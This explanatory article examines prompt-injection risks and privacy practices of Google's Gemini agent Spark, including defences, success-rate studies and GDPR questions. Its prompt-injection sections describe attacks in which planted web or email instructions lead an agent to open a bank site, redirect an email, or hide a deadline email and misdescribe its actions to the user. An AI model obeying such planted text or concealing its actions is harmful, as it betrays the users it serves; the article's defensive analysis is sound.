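According to SecurityWeek, Google researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive of billions of web pages, for known patterns of planted instructions, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms. Google explained that there were many false alarms because research papers and security blogs quote malicious instructions to discuss them.

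Malicious instructions found on web pages rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Some were meant to delete all the files on a user's computer, but Google thought them unlikely to work. Most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website owners, and the researchers found none of the advanced methods described in published studies.

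The scan suggests that serious attacks hidden in public web pages were still rare in early 2026. It provides little evidence about the risk to a mailbox, because Common Crawl does not contain private email. An attacker who wanted a particular person's data would have more reason to email them than to put up a web page and hope that their agent visited it.

### How Google defends against planted instructions

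Google uses several defences together, so an attack that gets past one may fail at the next. Some protect Gemini in Workspace, and others protect Gemini in Chrome, which Spark uses as its local browser. Google does not say on its help page which of these defences also apply to Spark's remote browser.

#### Training and reminders

Google trains Gemini on examples of planted instructions so that it learns to ignore them and carry on with the user's request. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, then uses AI to generate variations for training (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). It also surrounds the content Gemini reads with reminders to prioritize what the user asked for.

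Training has clearly helped, but Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledged that "no model is completely immune". Gavish writes that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". He describes tests that compare attacks with and without each defence, but does not publish the results. The only figure in his post, a 75% increase in the generation of synthetic data, measures Google's effort and does not show how well users are protected.

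#### Classifiers

Google (2025) says that when a user asks Gemini about their Workspace data, classifiers (models that sort content into categories, here harmless and malicious) filter out malicious instructions so that Gemini can answer from the safe content. It also says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That figure does not measure protection against prompt injection, since a planted instruction can arrive in an otherwise normal email.

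In Chrome, another classifier runs alongside the main model and checks every page the agent sees. It can stop an action if it finds that the page contains content meant to manipulate the agent. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, concedes that the classifier "cannot flag everything".

Willison is more sceptical of such filters. He argues that catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security, because attackers can keep trying until one gets through.

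#### Limits on which websites may exchange data

Browsers stop one website from reading another's data. An agent that can see both sites could get around this barrier by copying information from one to the other. Parker describes a design that partly restores the barrier by giving the agent two lists of sites for each task. The first list contains sites the agent may only read, and the second contains sites where it may also click and type.

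Suppose a user asks the agent to find a recipe and put the ingredients in a supermarket basket. The recipe site goes on the first list and the supermarket on the second. The user's bank is on neither, even if they are signed in to it. If a comment under the recipe contains an instruction to open the bank's website, a separate checking function has to approve the new site. This function doesn't process the comment, so the comment can't directly influence its decision about whether the bank is relevant to the task.

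The design is less useful against an attack within a permitted site, such as a false review on the supermarket's own website that could lead the agent to buy the wrong product. Chrome began with a simpler version that tracked only the list of sites where the agent may act. It is unclear whether Chrome now uses the full design. Berschadski (2026) wrote in August, in *Future Mode Part 2*, that Chrome limits the agent to sites relevant to its task, but did not mention the two lists.

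Web addresses that the model writes itself could contain private data, so Chrome also lets the agent open them only if they are known and public.

#### A second model that checks each action

The model that plans the agent's work has to read web pages, so an attacker can influence it. Chrome therefore uses a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, to check each proposed action before it happens. The critic receives a description of the action and the user's goal, but not the raw web page. If the action does not serve the goal, the critic rejects it and the first model has to try again. After repeated failures, the agent can hand control back to the user.

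If a user asked for a T-shirt and the agent proposed sending a message to a stranger, the critic should easily spot the mismatch. It would have more trouble with a harmful action that resembles the task. For example, if the user asked Spark to send a price proposal to Chris and a planted instruction replaced Chris's address with that of another Chris, the critic might approve the email because it is still addressed to a Chris.

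Berschadski writes that if an attack hijacks the agent, the critic "vetoes the action instantly". Parker more modestly calls the critic an "extra layer of defense", which is easier to believe because the critic is itself a language model and can make mistakes.

#### Confirmations

User confirmation is the last defence before an action takes effect. Chrome asks the user before the agent visits sensitive sites on a fixed list, such as banks. It also asks before the agent signs in with a saved password, which is never exposed to the model. Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" before purchases, messages and other serious steps on the web.

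These checks can stop an attack that has fooled every model, but only if the user notices something is wrong. A hijacked agent may make this harder by describing its action misleadingly.

Companies that build their own agents on Gemini may have less protection by default. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* reported that Google offers them two safeguards, a confirmation before sensitive actions and an automatic stop when the system detects prompt injection. Both are off unless the company turns them on.

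### Blocking data flows by rule

Training, classifiers and the critic all lower the chance that an attack succeeds, but they depend on a model's judgement, and an attacker can search for wording that misleads it. A fixed rule enforced by ordinary software does not depend on that judgement. If the software refuses to send files to unapproved addresses, it will refuse however persuasive the planted text is.

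CaMeL, a research design from Google DeepMind, builds a whole agent around this idea. It divides the work into three parts:

1. One model sees the user's request, but none of the untrusted content, and writes the plan as a short computer program.
2. A second model reads the emails or web pages and extracts the information that the plan needs, such as a date. It has no tools, so it can't act on anything it reads.
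3. Ordinary software runs the program. It records where each piece of data came from and checks whether the rules allow that data to go where the program would send it.

Suppose the flat-hunter asks such an agent to reply to her landlord with a viewing time. The plan is to read the landlord's email, check her calendar and write a reply. A planted instruction in the email can't add a step that opens her private spreadsheet, because the model that wrote the plan never saw the email. At worst, the attacker could make the second model extract the wrong information, such as the wrong date.

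Parker acknowledges that Chrome's critic is partly based on CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. In Chrome, however, the planning model reads the web page, and the critic, a second model that has not read it, then checks the result. Chrome can therefore change its plan when a website is not as expected, but its planner remains open to attack.

A strict design gives up that flexibility. The landlord might write, "Please choose a time using the form on our website." This instruction comes from an outsider, but the tenant would probably want her agent to follow it. An agent that plans everything in advance would have to stop and ask her, or fail to finish the job. Many useful requests are like this. A user who says "deal with the emails from my son's school" wants the agent to find out from the emails what needs doing. Asking about every such step would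 also add to approval fatigue.

Google already uses some fixed rules in Workspace. Gavish lists confirmations, the cleaning of web addresses and policies on which tools an agent may use in sequence. A tool-sequence policy could, for example, stop an agent from sharing a file straight after reading an email from a stranger. Google can change these rules faster than it can retrain a model, so it can respond sooner to a new attack.

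### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent test, a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models in simulated tasks. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent carried out a particular harmful action and hid this from the user in its final reply.

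In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. An instruction hidden in a marketing message makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user could miss the deadline even though no data leaves the account, so the attack doesn't require Willison's third condition. Spark's Monday email recap would be vulnerable to the same kind of attack, and it isn't clear whether Spark would ask for confirmation before marking an email as read.

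All 13 models failed at least some of the time. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro and least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The organisers then tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models and on two others that had not been in the competition, including Gemini 3 Pro.

| Model | Share of all competition attempts that succeeded | Share of the selected attacks that succeeded |
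|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not in the competition | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |

The second column of percentages is higher because it includes only attacks that had already worked on at least one model. Gemini 3 Pro resisted these attacks considerably better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but about one in six still worked on it.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, while real attackers usually have to guess. The competition also tested models without the classifiers, site limits and confirmations that Google adds to its products.

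The rates are too low in another respect, because they count only attacks that the model's final reply also concealed. A user who is asleep while a scheduled task runs gains little from learning about the attack the next morning. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final reply passed the concealment test in only about half of those cases, which gives the 8.5%.

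The paper's authors included employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but none from Google. However, the organisers hid the models' names from participants, so they are unlikely to have attacked Gemini harder on purpose.

Success rates can be much higher in other tests. In tasks based on legal work, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that planted instructions succeeded against an agent using Gemini 3 Pro 56.3% of the time. The rates were 58% to 59% for GPT-5.4 and 9.5% to 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, depending on the software around the model. Changing the recipient of a confidential email, a harmful action that closely resembles the user's own request, was among the most effective attacks. It succeeded up to 88.2% of the time against one agent using GPT-5.2.

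The 16% and 56.3% rates for Gemini 3 Pro come from different attacks and tasks, so neither is the model's overall rate. Claude did much better than Gemini in both studies, which suggests that the choice of model matters a lot.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests Gemini with adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's defences. SecurityWeek reported that, in an email scenario, the success rate of one such attack fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. These older results show a large improvement, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time.

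None of these figures describes the current Spark. It launched on Gemini 3.5, and both 2026 studies came out before Gemini 4. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), the safety and performance summary for one of the 3.5 models, includes no success rate for prompt injection. Newer models may well be more resistant, and Spark's other defences should stop some attacks that fool the model. Google could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing its own test results.

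### Why a small rate still matters

Suppose a freelance designer receives 20,000 emails a year, or about 55 a day, and lets an agent read them all. One email in 1,000 contains a planted instruction and has got past the spam filter, so the agent reads 20 such emails a year. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently.

If each attack has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.995 to the power of 20, or about 90%. The designer therefore has a nearly 10% chance of facing at least one successful attack during the year. The table compares this with the chance at the highest success rate in the competition, and shows the effect of a second defence that stops 90% of the attacks that succeed against the model.

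| Success rate against the model | Chance of a successful attack in a year | With the second defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 8.5% | 83% | 16% |

Several layers of defence clearly help. A designer might accept a 1% yearly risk of a successful attack on each user, but at a company with a million such users, about 10,000 would be successfully attacked every year.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker sends untested messages. In six countries, anyone can now open a Spark account without paying, so an attacker could test messages on their own account until one works, then send it to other people. When the competition's organisers repeated successful attacks on the same models, at least half worked again, even against the more resistant Claude and GPT models. If the attacker has already tested the message, the designer's risk from a single email could be closer to 50%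 than to 0.5%, unless another defence stops the attack.

Google's best defense against a prepared attacker is to respond quickly. Spark runs on Google's servers, so once Google spots a new attack, it can block it for every user at once, without waiting for anyone to install an update. Until it does, the attacker can send the same message to as many people as they like.

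## What happens to personal data

Spark handles a great deal of personal data even without an attack. People debating this often conflate four questions: what Spark reads, what Google keeps, whether Google's staff or training systems use the data, and what Spark gives to other companies. The answers differ, and so do the relevant settings.

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, dated 29 June 2026, and its accompanying FAQ, dated 10 August, explain most of what happens to data from personal accounts. Google wrote both before it made Spark free and added card payments and phone calls, so some details may have changed.

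### What Spark reads

Connecting Gmail lets Spark search the whole mailbox, but Spark doesn't have to read every message to do a job. Google says on its product page that Gemini "does not read your emails indiscriminately" and works under the user's direction. How much this limits Spark depends on the request. Spark has to read only one email to find a flight confirmation, but a week of emails for the Monday recap. If a schedule starts when a certain kind of email arrives, some part of the system presumably has to check every new message.

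Besides the contents of connected apps, Google lists other data it collects, including the steps the model takes while it works, screen captures from the remote browser and, on phones, call and message logs. When Gemini works in Chrome, it may use page content that the user can't see.

### What Google keeps

Google saves a person's chats with Gemini, and whatever they share with it, in a record called Gemini Apps Activity. Other data that Spark uses or produces is stored elsewhere, and each kind has its own rules.

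| Data | How long Google keeps it | How the user can delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Chats and task threads | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | In Gemini Apps Activity |
| Chats that human reviewers have read | Up to three years | The user can't |
| Remote browser data and remote computer files | No fixed period | In Spark's settings, or by turning Spark off |
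| Files that Spark created or changed | Until the user deletes them | In Drive, or wherever the file is |
| Records such as how often the person uses Gemini | As long as the Google Account exists | By deleting the account |

No single action deletes all of this data. Turning Spark off deletes the remote browser and computer data but leaves past tasks, threads and files. Deleting Gemini activity removes the threads but leaves the remote data. Disconnecting Gmail stops Spark from reading new mail, but anything it has already copied into a thread stays there.

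Suppose Spark summarises an email from a clinic and the user later deletes the email. Gemini may keep using the email for some days, and the summary stays in the task thread, which the user must delete separately. If a reviewer has already read the thread, Google can keep the reviewed copy for up to three years.

Google is more careful with location. It stores a device's location in the activity record only as a general area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. This protects users less when the task includes an address, as a grocery delivery does.

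### Human review and training

The Keep Activity setting controls whether Google saves new chats in the activity record. While it is on, Google uses the saved data to develop its services, including by training generative AI models, and human reviewers read some of the chats. While it is off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them unless the user sends feedback. Reviewers may still read some of these chats for safety reasons.

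Spark works only with Keep Activity on, according to Google's list of requirements for Gemini features. People with personal accounts therefore can't turn this setting off to keep their tasks out of training and still use Spark. This condition matters more than any of the retention periods, but it is easy to miss because Google presents Keep Activity as a choice and mentions its effect on Spark in a separate part of the page.

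It is less clear how much of a user's email can end up in training. In *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, Google promises not to train its general AI models on Workspace content without permission. But it adds that if people with personal accounts share this content with Gemini Apps, the content "may be used for model training and improvement". So Google might train on an email if Spark summarises it, but won't if Gemini summarises it inside Gmail.

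Thurrott's *Google Delivers Personal Intelligence in Gemini (Mostly) Worldwide* reports that Google doesn't train the models behind Personal Intelligence on users' Gmail or Photos. That could be true even if Google trains on tasks and answers, which may quote from emails. Google could clarify this by saying whether it removes such quotations before training.

Google disconnects chats from the user's account before it sends them to outside reviewers. Reviewers may still be able to identify the user, since an email usually contains names and often a signature with a phone number. Google therefore asks people not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. That advice is sensible for a chat, where the user types the information, but it is harder to follow with Spark, because the user may type only "sort out Friday's dinner" and the agent fetches the information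 itself.

Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show people ads, and promises to tell them if that changes. But when someone pays through Google Pay from Gemini, Google may use the transaction history for ads, depending on the person's settings.

### Work and school accounts

Organisations that use Workspace get stronger terms. Google sets out these terms in its privacy hub for Workspace customers, updated on 6 October 2026. The table compares them with the terms for personal accounts.

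| | Personal account | Work or school account |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides how long Google keeps chats | The user; 18 months by default | The administrator; 18 months by default |
| Human review | Of some chats | Only with permission |
| Training of AI models | Yes, while Keep Activity is on | Not outside the organisation without permission |
| How long Google keeps feedback | Up to three years | Up to 18 months |
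| Personal Intelligence | Optional | Not available |

Google doesn't name Spark in this hub. Chrome Unboxed said in July that Spark requires a personal account, so most users have probably been on the weaker terms.

The stronger terms have gaps too. They don't cover third-party apps that employees use with Gemini, which have terms of their own.

Google already runs Gemini on businesses' private mail without using that mail for training. It could offer the same to consumers by separating the setting that saves their tasks from the one that allows training. Google would then lose useful data, since records of an agent's mistakes are probably among the best material for improving it, and this may explain the present rule.

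### What Spark passes to other companies

Spark chooses which websites to use for a task and, once the user approves the plan, what information to give them. That information can include the names, contact details, files and preferences that Google warns about on its help page.

If a user asks Spark to find a hotel in Lisbon for a wedding anniversary, it might enter the dates on four booking sites to compare prices. Four companies would then know when the user will be away from home, although only one gets the booking. A person comparing prices by hand would reveal the same dates, but would know which sites had them and would be less likely to mention the anniversary.

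More data can also improve the result. Google says on its auto browse page that Gemini may use data from connected apps to complete web tasks "more accurately". For example, an agent that knows the user's shoe size can order shoes that fit. A rule that Spark should share as little as possible would therefore sometimes work against what the user wants.

Once another company has the data, that company's privacy policy applies. Deleting the task from Gemini doesn't delete the company's copy. Custom apps, which users connect by entering a server's address, carry the most risk. Google warns that it doesn't monitor or secure them, and that connecting one may expose passwords, devices and accounts. Google added this warning to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* in the edition of 29 June, the day it introduced custom apps to Spark.

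### A medical detail and a restaurant booking

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that privacy means information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. A patient expects a doctor to tell a specialist about an illness, but not to tell the patient's employer. The theory offers a better test than the amount of data that leaves the account, because some disclosures are harmless and even welcome.

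Applying the theory means asking who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. A change in any of these can turn a proper disclosure into a violation.

Suppose a manager asks Spark to book a restaurant for a team dinner for eight. One of the team, Tom, has emailed to say that he has coeliac disease, so he can't eat gluten, and that he would rather his colleagues didn't know. Spark finds Tom's email and could use it in several ways.

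| What Spark does | Who learns something | Does it fit the terms on which Tom shared it? |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for restaurants with gluten-free menus | The search site, but nothing about Tom | Yes |
| Asks the restaurant for one gluten-free meal | The restaurant, without a name | Yes; this is why Tom wrote |
| Tells the restaurant that Tom has coeliac disease | The restaurant, with a name | Doubtful |
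| Explains the choice of restaurant in the calendar invitation | All of Tom's colleagues | No |

Defining privacy as secrecy would be too strict, because even asking for the gluten-free meal would count as a breach. The manager connected Gmail and asked Spark to arrange the dinner, so a definition based on permission would wrongly allow even the calendar invitation.

The third row is the difficult one, because kitchen staff may take more care to avoid traces of gluten if they know that the guest has a disease and not just a preference. Spark could write "one guest has coeliac disease", which gives the staff what they need without naming Tom. To choose this wording, Spark would have to work out both why the restaurant wants the information and why Tom's colleagues shouldn't have it.

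The task thread may now contain Tom's diagnosis, and a human reviewer at Google or one of its contractors could also read it, which the manager would never see. Tom shared the diagnosis so that he could eat safely at a dinner. He would hardly expect it to be used to improve an AI model, even if the restaurant booking went perfectly.

*Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*, an October 2026 Google Research post by Eugene Bagdasarian and Marco Gruteser, draws on contextual integrity. It says that agents must "understand and be constrained by contextual behavioral norms", and calls for research on the model, the user and the system around the agent. For the team dinner, the model could recognise Tom's request for discretion, the manager could check the wording, and the system could stop health information from entering an invitation. The post is a research agenda and does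 not describe safeguards that people already have.

Google has one simple rule of this kind for Workspace customers. When people outside an organisation can see a document, the Gemini side panel in that document by default stops drawing on the organisation's Gmail and Drive. The rule depends only on who could receive the information, so it would not help Tom, whose colleagues all work for the same organisation.

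A weakness of contextual integrity is that people have not yet settled what norms should apply to agents. Some would let an agent mention their allergies to any restaurant, while others would want it to ask first. If companies set the norms first, people may come to expect whatever the products already do. The theory is useful for identifying a bad disclosure like the calendar invitation, but Google can't use it to decide how to treat everyone's email.

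### The critics' case

Roth (2026) argues in *Google's AI future demands trust — and your personal data*, an article for The Verge, that Google's new products depend on "a trove of personal information". Rival companies let people connect accounts from elsewhere, but Google has an advantage because it already holds much of the data, behind what Roth calls "a simple opt-in menu". Roth acknowledges that connecting the data is optional, but thinks Google's plans for AI depend on people agreeing to it.

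Roth describes a demonstration in which Woodward selected documents on a computer and had Spark email a dog boarder about the dogs' allergies and vaccinations. Few people would object to that message, but Roth worries about where people will draw the line once an assistant needs this much access to be useful.

Continuous access also weakens consent, which strengthens the critics' case. A chatbot receives what a person decides to show it. Someone who connects Gmail to Spark in May to get newsletter summaries also gives it access to a diagnosis that arrives by email in November, which they could not have properly considered when they connected the account.

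Spark can also combine facts from different services. Together, a calendar entry every Thursday at four, a pharmacy receipt and a saved route to a hospital suggest that someone is having treatment, even if each reveals little alone. Personal Intelligence is designed to make such connections, mostly for harmless purposes such as travel tips. Google lists "personalized insights" among the data it collects, so it could also store a guess about someone's health.

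A single company, Google, would hold all of this data. Android Central's *It's getting harder to ignore Gemini in Google services* is by a columnist who has had a Gmail account for almost two decades and has 11 years of pictures in Google Photos. The columnist accepted that Google used this data for targeted ads but is wary of feeding it to Gemini. People gave Google these records at different times and for different reasons, long before an agent could search them all in seconds. A single change in Google's policy could now affect all of these records.

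The people who write to Spark's users have the strongest complaint, though Roth doesn't discuss them. Tom never agreed to anything, has no setting to change, and may not know that his manager uses Spark. Google asks users to get permission before they record other people in Gemini Live. Requiring permission for every incoming email would be absurd, but without it Tom has no say.

### What the replies answer

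Google already stores the mail in Gmail, so connecting Gmail to Spark doesn't hand the messages to a new company. But that doesn't justify new uses of them, such as letting a reviewer read a summary of an email that Google stored so that Tom's manager could read it. Spark can also give Google data that it didn't have before, such as pages from a pharmacy's website or files on a Mac.

Spark is also optional, which largely answers the objection that Google is forcing an agent on its users. AARP's *What I Learned at Google's Big Tech Conference* quotes the technology analyst Carolina Milanesi as saying, "I'm not going to use an agent that I don't trust." But anyone who does use Spark has to accept the training, though many people would want the agent without it. The manager's choice to use Spark also can't count as Tom's.

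Users can disconnect apps to limit what Spark reads from then on, for example if they are uneasy about the combination of services it can access. Disconnecting an app doesn't take back what Spark has already saved or shared. It also helps little with email, because the most private messages arrive in the same inbox as newsletters.

None of these replies helps Tom much. The best is that people who send an email have never controlled what happens to it next. His manager could forward it, print it or let a human assistant read it, and most people accept this. The argument holds for an agent that only does what such an assistant would do. It doesn't hold when the provider may also keep a copy for three years or train on it, which nobody would expect of an assistant. The comparison would be much fairer if Google stopped using consumers' tasks for training and improvement.

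### Where Spark is not available

Google's help page listed the same four exclusions in October as in July: the European Economic Area (the European Union plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria.

On 3 December, Google extended the free version from six countries to 184 more markets. *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* (Simons, 2026) reports that Europe does not have it yet. *Gemini Tasks Is Now Free in 190 Countries* (Kowalski, 2026) also reports that the UK and the EU remain excluded. It is less clear whether Nigeria is included, because Simons does not mention it and the October help page predates the expansion.

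Google has not said why Spark is unavailable in Europe. *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that Google had given no reason and that Europeans pay the same prices for plans that lack Spark. Simons writes that the cause is "ostensibly" privacy regulation, but this is the reporter's inference. Woodward has said only that Google hopes to enable the feature for Europe next.

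Privacy law may be a reason, but having such a law isn't enough to explain it, since Japan, Korea and Canada have them too and were among the first six countries to get Spark free. Competition law may also be a reason. Constantin reports that Google would soon have to let rival assistants on Android match its own in Europe. Apple held back its new Siri from the EU after the European Commission, which enforces these rules, rejected all its proposals. Apple blamed demands to give rival assistants the same system access as Siri.

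Such a rule would ease the worry that one company holds everything, because people could choose an agent from another company. But it would also let more companies read the same private mail.

### What data-protection law would require

If Google launches Spark in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) will apply. A company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data under this law. Google already sets out its bases for Gemini in general:

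- It relies on its contract with the user to carry out requests.
- It relies on "legitimate interests" to improve its products and train models. This basis requires a company to weigh its own interests against those of the people whose data it uses.
- It relies on consent for certain features, such as Gemini's memory of past chats.

Google also relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for processing data about other people, and gives the example of summarising an email from a named contact. This covers Tom's message. The basis seems reasonable for finding him a meal, which benefits him too. It is harder to defend for training, because he gains little from it and doesn't know it may happen.

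Tom's diagnosis raises a further difficulty, because the GDPR forbids companies to process health data unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent. An agent that searches a whole mailbox will come across such data even if nobody intends it to. If the dinner is private, the manager probably has no duties under the GDPR, which exempts purely personal activities. That exemption doesn't cover the company that provides the software, or a dinner that the manager organises for an employer.

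The principle of data minimisation limits a company to the data it needs for its purpose, so giving Spark access to one folder or one sender would be easier to defend than giving it access to all of Workspace. A company must also assess the risks before it processes data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. An agent that reads private mail for millions of people would very probably need such an assessment.

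People can object to Google's use of their data or ask for corrections through its Help Center. These rights are useful to Spark's own users, but someone who emailed a user would first have to learn that Spark had read the message. The GDPR generally requires companies to inform people when they obtain their data from someone else. It makes an exception where this would take disproportionate effort, and Google could argue that contacting everyone who corresponds with a Spark user would take such effort.

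Although Spark isn't offered in Europe, it can read an email that someone in Berlin sends to a user in Chicago. It is uncertain whether the GDPR covers this, because the law applies to companies outside the EU mainly when they offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour, and the person in Berlin has only sent an email.
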